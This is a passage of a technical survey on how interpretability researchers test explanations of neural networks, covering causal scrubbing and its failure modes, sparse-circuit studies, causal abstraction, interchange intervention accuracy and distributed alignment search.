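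The other example uses XOR. The program receives two random bits and outputs the first, but the correct answer is the XOR of the two. The false hypothesis is that the program outputs the second bit. The program and its scrubbed version, which outputs a random bit, are both wrong about half the time, with measured losses of 0.50 and 0.51. This example is less worrying because the program does no better than chance, so there is no performance to explain. Shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero.

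Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, which Redwood Research's team had also started to do. This works for the program that adds 2 too many, where the average error falls to 1 on inputs that end in 1 and rises to 3 on those that end in −1. But it can still miss some cases. If the fourth number could also be 0, an input ending in 0 would get errors of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, which again average 2.

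Comparing the scrubbed output with the original output would be a stricter test, since the two differ in half of the cases above. In the discussion of the Scheurer experiments, Shlegeris defended average losses, arguing that understanding random interference doesn't help predict how a network will behave on new data. Other commenters replied that a part of the network that helps and harms equally on one dataset, such as a leftover memorised rule, may matter a lot on another. They seem right, because a researcher can't tell whether a part is harmless noise before finding out what it does.

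### Giving the model the answers

Swaps can also make a network much better than it is. In an appendix to the original work, Chan and colleagues describe a game about hashes. A hash function scrambles a number so thoroughly that a model that can't compute it can only guess the result. The model receives a number and a mode, easy or hard, and has to give the last bit of the number's hash or say "I don't know". It scores these points:

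| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes should guess in easy mode, where guessing earns (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 points on average. In hard mode guessing would earn (10 − 20) / 2 = −5, so it should say "I don't know". The two modes are equally common, so the model averages 0.25 points.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. If a hard question has the answer 1, the test replaces the input with a random one for which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half of these are hard inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0 points. The other half are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is the right answer to the original question and scores 10 points. Hard questions therefore average 5 points.

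On an easy question, half of the replacements are hard inputs, which earn nothing. The rest are easy inputs on which the model makes the same guess as before, and these still average 0.5. Easy questions therefore average 0.25 points, and the overall average is

(5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625

This is more than ten times the real score. The extra points come from the researcher, who must use the correct hashes to choose the replacements and so passes them to the model.

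A careful researcher would notice a tenfold improvement, but a small one is more dangerous because it can offset the damage from another mistake in the hypothesis and make the total look right. Redwood Research describes two ways this could happen in real networks.

Some parts of a network suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, those parts only make the network perform worse, so a hypothesis that leaves them out makes the scrubbed network perform better than the real one. The hypothesis can then also leave out something useful and still get a good score. The head that pushes the output away from the right answer in the John and Mary task is one such part.

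The other way involves errors that normally occur together. If two errors in a network's estimate are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If the test draws them from different inputs, the variance falls to 2, which halves the squared error they cause. Something similar happened when mixing more inputs raised the score for the parenthesis classifier's horizon head.

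### Hypotheses that the test cannot distinguish

Causal scrubbing distinguishes hypotheses only by which inputs they treat as equivalent. If the reviews in a dataset praise the food exactly when they praise the service, then "this unit detects praise for the food" and "this unit detects praise for the service" allow the same swaps and get the same score. If two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, mistaking one for the other lowers the score only slightly.

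Causal scrubbing also requires exact equality. If a unit represents a proportion, the test won't swap its activation between an input where the proportion is 0.50 and one where it is 0.51. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is inconsistent, given that researchers accept hypotheses with scores well below 100%. The team had experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, so that near matches can count, but had not settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

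The dataset may also lack the inputs a swap needs. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one such text exists on the web. The algorithm picks at random from all matching inputs, including the original, so if only the original matches, it swaps the activation with itself and that part of the hypothesis passes automatically. The same would happen with a continuous feature whose value differs on every input. Researchers could avoid this by writing new inputs with the required property instead of searching for them.

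Finally, a hypothesis can be too coarse. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that receives two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. They tested the hypothesis that the program checks whether x₀ > x₁, using a single node for the whole calculation. The two checks are equivalent for positive numbers, and the scrubbed loss was 0. But they give different results for 2 and −3, since 2 is greater than −3 but ½ is not less than −⅓. A perfect score on the original data would not reveal this difference, so Scheurer and colleagues recommend more specific hypotheses.

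### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

Shlegeris later regretted that the team had presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now prefers to say that it derives one strong prediction from a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps at once will leave average performance unchanged. A false prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but a true one means only that the hypothesis has survived one experiment. On this reading, the hypothesis implies that every permitted set of swaps is harmless, so one could also go beyond the most random set and look for the one that makes the hypothesis look worst.

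Chan and colleagues had proposed an equivalent method, adversarial validation, and they credit the idea largely to ARC, a research group that works on formal explanations of neural networks. An adversary adds further claims to the hypothesis, and the combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition do. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original omitted something important. In the hash game, the adversary could add that the output depends on the mode. Hard inputs would then be swapped only with other hard inputs, where the model always outputs "I don't know", and the score would fall from 2.625 to the true 0.25. In the XOR example, the adversary could add that the program distinguishes 01 from 11. Scrubbing would then preserve the program's mistakes on those two inputs but still scramble its correct answers on 00 and 10, so the loss would rise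 from 0.5 to 0.75.

The same approach fails on the program that adds 2 too many. Its error after a swap is

error = 2 + (number swapped in) − (true fourth number)

which is never negative. Additions to the hypothesis only divide the inputs into smaller groups. Shuffling the fourth numbers within each group doesn't change their average, so the average error stays at 2 whatever the adversary adds.

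A commenter on the Scheurer experiments suggested letting a stronger adversary replace all supposedly equivalent values with whichever one increases the error most. In this example, the adversary sets the fourth number to 1 every time. The errors are then 2 and 4, averaging 3, which exposes the false hypothesis. But another commenter noted that a worst case probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

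Chan and colleagues could not find a way to combine two hypotheses that draw the network as different graphs. The adversary needs the same freedom to redraw the graph as the original researchers. But the researchers might draw a sum of three numbers with a node for the sum of the first two, while the adversary uses a node for the sum of the last two, and it isn't obvious what single graph would include both. ARC had also worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and they see explanations of networks as arguments that later arguments may overturn.

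*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) already uses a simpler kind of adversary. It splits a language model's weights into many small components and estimates which ones matter on each input. Each supposedly unimportant component is then multiplied by a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (unchanged). Testing every combination would take too many runs, so the training procedure tries random multipliers and also searches for the ones that do the most damage. This avoids the problem of combining graphs, since the adversary only varies how much of each component is removed.

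### Why the team gave up on it

Some months after the original experiments, Shlegeris had come to doubt what the scores meant, but he wrote that a score of 95% would still have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. The examples above suggest that even this standard would be too lenient if the network makes many mistakes. At the time, he proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging the explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

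In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris judged that causal scrubbing's main contribution was to show that the field's explanations were poor, including the standard account of induction heads. He said this helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad of that, and wished they had never tried to produce faithful explanations at all. He thought measuring faithfulness had little point because nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size.

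Shlegeris gave three reasons why few others had taken up the method: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers were not very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful. The second reason may be the most important, since a researcher who runs the test voluntarily has little to gain from a low score. But low scores may partly reflect the test itself. An early commenter worried that its standard for a genuine circuit is too strict, and, as noted earlier, the unnatural combinations of activations may account for some of the damage.

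The record on small networks is better. Someone who replied to Shlegeris had written their own version of the test and found that published explanations of how toy networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. One developer of ACDC, a widely cited program that searches for circuits automatically, says that causal scrubbing inspired it. ACDC removes connections one by one if patching them hardly changes the result, so it finds hypotheses rather than testing complete ones.

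### Circuits in sparse networks

The most ambitious attempt to meet the standard came from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left each unit with few connections, which should make the network easier to explain. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same loss.

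One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

In the circuit for closing nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the complete model did then close nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Shlegeris had proposed this kind of practical success as the real test of an explanation, and the successful prediction seems better evidence for this one than a high score would be.

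Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. They divide this standard into two conditions, first that activations with supposedly the same meaning must be interchangeable, and second that an irrelevant unit must be able to take any value it has on ordinary text. To examine the first condition, they forced each unit in a circuit to take one of only two values. The circuits could still do some tasks but not others. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so they used mean ablation instead.

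Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against the objections that Chan and colleagues had raised. They argue that even if average values are unnatural, this matters only when the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant units, and that it should then usually harm performance rather than help. The method would therefore tend to make circuits look worse than they are. They also checked that removing the circuit from an otherwise intact network ruins the network's performance, and found that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than patching between pairs of prompts. In one task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so patching misses the units that copy the name.

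The weak point is the claim that unnatural values usually do harm. The algorithm searches a huge number of combinations for one that gives a low loss, so it will find the unusual ones that help, even though the claim may be true of a unit picked at random.

Jacob Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), suggests that this does happen. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories, searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", and found that about ten units were enough. The same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 units, this circuit was right more than 95% of the time, although nothing in training would have taught the model this task.

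In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, which means they had used the second person's gender. The complete model chose correctly in 81% of such sentences.

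Drori set the removed units to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's own circuits are wrong, only that a small, readable circuit with a low loss can misdescribe the network it came from. A commenter explained this as another form of cancellation, in which the search removes important units whose effects happen to offset each other. Resampling would make that harder, because the removed units' values would vary between runs. The commenter's proposed remedy is an adversary that chooses which removed units to restore. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

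Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict. Gao and colleagues think some variant of it will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in their circuits.

### Uses in 2026

A November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate a circuit. The complete causal scrubbing algorithm seems less widely used than this suggests. Its most widely adopted part is probably resampling, which replaces activations with values from other inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

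Some recent methods borrow more from causal scrubbing. *ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) keeps a proposed circuit intact and resamples the rest of the network, but its main aim is to find out whether other circuits would pass the same test equally well. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the same causal principle to transformers trained on sequences from an artificial random process. The researchers specify the process exactly, so they can compare a proposed explanation with the truth, as Scheurer and colleagues did, but here the network has learned its own solution.

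## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction

To test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, researchers make matching interventions on both and check whether they respond in the same way. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model of it. Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm that a hypothesis describes, and uses the hypothesis only to decide which of the network's activations may be swapped.

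### Two routes to the same result

Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. A translation τ turns each state of L into a state of H, and a second translation ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

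In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe 99 people voting on a proposition after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simple model replaces these with the vote totals of three groups of 33 and a variable for the outcome. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and adding up each group's votes gives the same totals, or the same probabilities for them, as running it in the simple model. But making voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart in the simple model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters. The two models therefore match only for some interventions, such as those on the advertisements.

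Beckers and Halpern started from a 2017 definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, which they considered too permissive. It compared probabilities, which can be the same even when the mechanisms differ. For example, a lamp that copies a fair coin and a lamp that does the opposite are both lit half the time. The definition also let researchers choose ω separately from τ, which could hide a mismatch between the interventions. Beckers and Halpern therefore required the match to hold for any probabilities, and let τ determine ω. In their most restrictive version, constructive abstraction, each simple variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Beckers and Halpern conjectured, roughly, that if the match covers every intervention on the simple model, the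 detailed variables must fall into such groups.

The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues extends the theory to variables that are spread across many neurons. It also shows that any constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging values is easy to get wrong, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

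½ [max(x − y, 0) + max(y − x, 0) + (x + y)]

For 7 and 3, this is ½ (4 + 0 + 10) = 7. Geiger and colleagues merge the first two terms into a variable that records only which number is larger, and the resulting algorithm outputs that number. They present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails their condition. If we run the network on 2 and 1 but patch in the first two terms from the run on 7 and 3, it outputs ½ (4 + 0 + 3) = 3.5. The same patch doesn't change the algorithm's variable, because the first number is larger in both runs, so the algorithm still outputs 2. The network uses the size of the gap between the numbers, so a correct abstraction has to keep it.

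### Swapping a sum between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. Their introductory example is a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b at some location and then adds c. They test it with an interchange intervention, which uses a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, here (4, 5, 6):

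1. Run the algorithm on the source and record a + b, which is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set a + b to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activation at the location that supposedly holds a + b.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activation in place, and check whether it outputs 12.

The last two steps are ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds an exact prediction of what the patch will do.

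An output of 12 is weak evidence, however, because other hypotheses predict it too. A post by the Stanford AI Lab uses the same source with the base (1, 3, 5), which turns out to be a better test:

| What the location holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| a | 9 | 12 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
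| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |

With the first base, every source digit is three higher than the base digit, so all three possible pairs of digits give 12. With the second base, only a + b gives 14. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs, and therefore a million such pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source were always the same input, the interventions would change nothing, and IIA would measure how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can agree with the algorithm on every ordinary input and still have a low IIA if it computes the answers differently.

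A perfect score on all million pairs would show that the rest of the network uses this location only for the sum of a and b, but not that the network has already added them by this point. If the location held the two digits separately, the patch would copy over 4 and 5, later layers could add them, and the output would still be 12. The 2021 paper concludes from a perfect match that the network has combined the digits into a sum at this location, but the test can't establish that.

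### Variables spread across neurons

The 2021 experiments searched for locations one by one, and each variable of the algorithm had to occupy its own part of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can miss a perfect match. Their example is a network that receives two bits, p and q, and should answer "yes" if both are 1. It computes

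h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both bits are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should change the answer to "yes". But if we swap h₁, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is still "no", because h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. If we rotate the activations back, p and q occupy separate coordinates. We can then swap the coordinate for p and rotate the result by 20 degrees again, which gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "yes".

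Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and a number of coordinates, k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source.
4. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to undo the rotation, and let the network finish its calculation.
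5. Swap the variable between the same two inputs in the algorithm, and adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

The procedure repeats this for many pairs of inputs, changing only R and keeping the network's weights fixed. The k coordinates define a subspace, a set of directions in the activations that may involve every neuron. The matrix R is the alignment map here. As Grant and colleagues describe the method, any invertible function could replace it, but this freedom can make the test much too easy to pass.

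DAS trains the alignment on the hypothesis's predictions, so it searches for the alignment that fits the hypothesis best. Compared with the same score at a guessed location, a low score after this search is therefore stronger evidence against the hypothesis, and a high score is weaker evidence for it.

### Equal or unequal pairs

In the main experiment of the 2023 paper, a small network receives four objects and judges whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The network solved the task perfectly. The best IIA for each hypothesis was as follows, where guessing would give about 0.50:

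| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

All three algorithms solve the task, but only those that compare the objects within a pair match the first layer. The scores fall in later layers, presumably because the network has already combined the two comparisons. For the algorithm in the top row, an exhaustive search over groups of neurons in the first layer reached only 0.60, so searching without the rotation would have missed most of the structure. The scores come from the same data that trained the rotation, but a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 free parameters, so it could probably memorise few of the answers.

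Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the network was just storing the objects side by side. They trained a second rotation to locate the first object's identity inside the subspace for "the first pair is equal". Its IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, so this subspace seems to encode the result of the comparison but not the objects.

The same check changed the conclusion of their other experiment. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The answer depends on which word is more general and on whether the sentences contain a negation. An algorithm with one variable for each of these facts had an IIA of 1.00 at the ninth layer. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into parts that held the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was apparently still storing both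 words, like the adder that stores two digits side by side. From the perfect score alone, a researcher would have placed the comparison too early in the network.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were far larger than the input. They take this as evidence that DAS can't construct new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the result for the large ones means that above-chance IIA isn't enough to show that a network has learned the algorithm.

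### A language model with seven billion parameters

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The new version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns k, which the researcher has to choose in DAS. It starts with soft boundaries between the swapped and unswapped coordinates and gradually sharpens them. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

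Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

| Proposed intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

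They conclude that Alpaca checks the price against the two limits. They have good evidence for these checks but weaker evidence against the other variables, because apart from one control position, they looked for each variable only from the first digit of the price onwards. The range comes earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could store it there and still check both limits later.

The algorithms never make mistakes, so many of Alpaca's ordinary errors lower the score of even a correct hypothesis. Scores close to Alpaca's accuracy of 85% are therefore about as high as one could expect. Scores can exceed that figure because a swap sometimes corrects an error.

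The most convincing results come from changing the prompt after training the rotation. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. For the algorithm with two checks, adding irrelevant text or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" lowered the IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. These tests matter because R has 16.8 million entries at this scale, which makes the search very flexible. In an untrained network of the same design, the search reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but the IIA fell to zero on all of these changed prompts.

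### Training the network to fit the algorithm

Researchers can also keep the alignment fixed and train the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this as interchange intervention training. For the adder, researchers decide in advance which location should hold a + b. They then train the network on ordinary sums and also train it to output 14 when it processes (1, 3, 5) with that location's activation replaced by the one from (4, 5, 6).

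This avoids the search for an alignment, but it can't explain a network already trained in the usual way. It also requires an algorithm for the task, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art model had yet used a design or training objective centred on interpretability.

### How the test differs from causal scrubbing

Jenner and colleagues (2023) compared interchange interventions with causal scrubbing, which makes only swaps that would leave every value in the algorithm unchanged. In the adder, causal scrubbing could patch a + b from (2, 1, 8) into (1, 2, 3), because the sum is 3 in both, and the output should stay at 6. Unlike an interchange intervention, it would never patch in a 9 and check whether the output becomes 12.

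This is why causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis in which every node stores all the information it receives, so causal scrubbing has nothing to swap. Interchange interventions reject this hypothesis because an algorithm that only stores its inputs doesn't produce the network's output.

Causal scrubbing also compares averages, whereas errors can't cancel in IIA because it compares outputs one at a time. For the program that always adds 2 too many, an algorithm that ignored the fourth number could match the program's output at most half the time, because that number is equally often 1 or −1.

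Causal scrubbing is stricter in one respect, because its tree of copied nodes lets it mix more inputs. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and B and C both feed D. With ordinary patching, B and C can each come from a different input, so D combines at most two. In the tree, D can receive B from one input and a version of C that combines A from a second input with B from a third. Jenner and colleagues expect some hypotheses to fail only on such mixtures. For large hypotheses, an interchange intervention needs much less compute, because the compute grows only in proportion to their size. A commenter who uses causal scrubbing saw the tree more as a way to express more precise hypotheses, such as that one head matters only for one later head, than as a stricter test.

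If a hypothesis specifies a complete algorithm, interchange interventions seem a better test than causal scrubbing, because they check what changes as well as what stays the same. Causal scrubbing can also test hypotheses that don't specify a complete algorithm, such as the claims about induction heads, which specified only where the relevant information travels.

### Why a perfect score is not enough

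An IIA of 100% is weaker than causal abstraction, which requires the whole state of the algorithm to match after an intervention, whereas IIA compares only the output. Suppose we add a step to the adder's algorithm that computes whether a + b is even, never use the result, and claim that a neuron with no effect on the output holds this variable. Swapping the variable doesn't change the output of the network or the algorithm, so IIA stays at 100% even though the network may contain no such step. The claim fails under causal abstraction, because patching a + b from 3 to 8 changes the extra variable in the algorithm but need not change the neuron. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness as IIA. Jenner and colleagues suggest that preferring simpler explanations might exclude such invented steps, but don't know whether it would exclude all of them.

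The early experiments also swapped only one variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that makes several copies of the same calculation and outputs the majority result, so replacing any one copy never changes the output. They constructed a false algorithm that gives the copies different jobs and still passes every test that swaps one variable. Later versions of the test swap several variables at once and reject this algorithm. If the algorithm has only one intermediate variable, neither problem arises, and a perfect score on all pairs of inputs implies causal abstraction.

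Comparing intermediate steps requires an explicit translation from activations to the algorithm's values. Jenner had earlier proposed learning this translation and checking only the next step after each node. This check can usefully tolerate small errors. If a network simulated a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the algorithm used 32-bit numbers, every step would nearly match. Tests that compare final outputs would reject the algorithm, because tiny errors grow until the two simulations diverge. But checking step by step often accepts an explanation that mentions only one of two identical circuits.

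### Where an algorithm fits and where it doesn't

Most scores are well below 100%, and a single score isn't enough to tell whether a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong on some inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies partial matches in a version of GPT-2 that adds three numbers. It compares algorithms that, at an intermediate step, have added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

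In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if patching in either direction has the effect the algorithm predicts. They connect every such pair in a graph, then search it for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

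Their first test used GPT-2 fine-tuned to evaluate "(u and v) or w", where u, v and w are each true half the time. They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that a certain location holds the final answer, and its IIA was about 0.78. In the group of inputs where the hypothesis worked, "u and v" was always false, so the final answer was the same as w, which suggests that the location actually holds w.

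A short calculation supports this. If the location holds only w, the network and the algorithm always agree when the source's w is true. When w is false, the network outputs the base's value of "u and v" and the algorithm outputs the source's value. Each is true a quarter of the time, so they agree with probability ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾ = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then looked for "u and v" in the same way and recovered the network's whole calculation. They also ruled out the formula "(u or w) and (v or w)", which gives the same answers through different steps.

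In the second test, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements, such as one saying who filled a cup with beer, and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. On new questions that a classifier assigned to the good group by position alone, IIA was 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's activations raised IIA to 98%. So the model seems to use position near the ends of the list, but it needs some other method in the middle.

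The last test is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the subspace in which Llama-3.1-8B represents the language of a city, and found one with an IIA of only 14.3%. When they divided the inputs, they got groups dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would get the same high score. A group is informative only if the variable takes different values within it. The low overall score is better evidence about this subspace because it includes swaps between languages.

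All of these methods need someone to propose an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying what it is. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a variant's internal vectors are as similar to the other network's as to those of the network it was made from. A score near 1 means that the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

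On the task with John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 or higher within each of two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers would still have to find the algorithm in a small model, but they could then apply the explanation to a larger one.

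## Whether an explanation that passes is true or unique

Several algorithms can match the same network in every interchange intervention. They can't all describe how the network works, unless they are the same algorithm described in different ways. Researchers have therefore asked how often this happens and whether other evidence can distinguish between the algorithms.

### Every explanation of a very small network

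Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied multi-layer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One can explain such a network either by finding a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then interpreting what the circuit's units compute, or by starting with an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that match the algorithm's variables.

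One XOR network contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. A search that started from candidate algorithms instead found 159 perfect mappings, counting only minimal ones.

Some differences between interpretations are harmless. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two bits, x and y, with two units. One unit has a high activation when at least one bit is 1, the other has a high activation unless both bits are 1, and the output is 1 when both activations are high. The units compute OR and NAND if "high" means true, or NOR and AND if it means false. Reading each unit either way gives four interpretations, which all predict the same result for every swap. Interpretations differ in a real way when they describe different intermediate steps. For example, a network could instead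 compute XOR as "x but not y, or y but not x", and editing one of its units would then have different effects.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider an algorithm whose variables each correspond to a separate block of coordinates in the network. They prove that every explanation built on those blocks remains valid if one recodes the values within a block or reorders the coordinates while keeping track of their blocks, and that any other recoding invalidates at least one explanation. For example, suppose two bits x₁ and x₂ are separate variables, and one describes them instead by y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, which no longer sets one variable to a fixed value.

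This theorem assumes a correct explanation. It can show which differences between explanations don't matter, but not which of two conflicting explanations is right. In a small test on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues edited a concept in one network's representation and transferred the edit to four other networks with little loss of accuracy, after excluding six more that reconstructed the data badly.

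The number of possible circuits doubles with every unit that a circuit can include or leave out, so nobody can repeat the enumeration on a network of useful size. Larger networks can also contain more redundant circuits. Training one network on several functions at once should reduce the number of perfect explanations, because shared units have to satisfy more requirements, but more than one may remain.

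It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of an XOR network has to pass very few tests. A language model can receive vastly more inputs, each of which could rule out a wrong explanation, but it also has vastly more units from which to build wrong explanations.

### Matching any algorithm with a flexible enough map

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

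- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values from other inputs. Sutter and colleagues summarise this as showing that any network can be matched to any algorithm, but the theorem is narrower, because the last assumption requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs.

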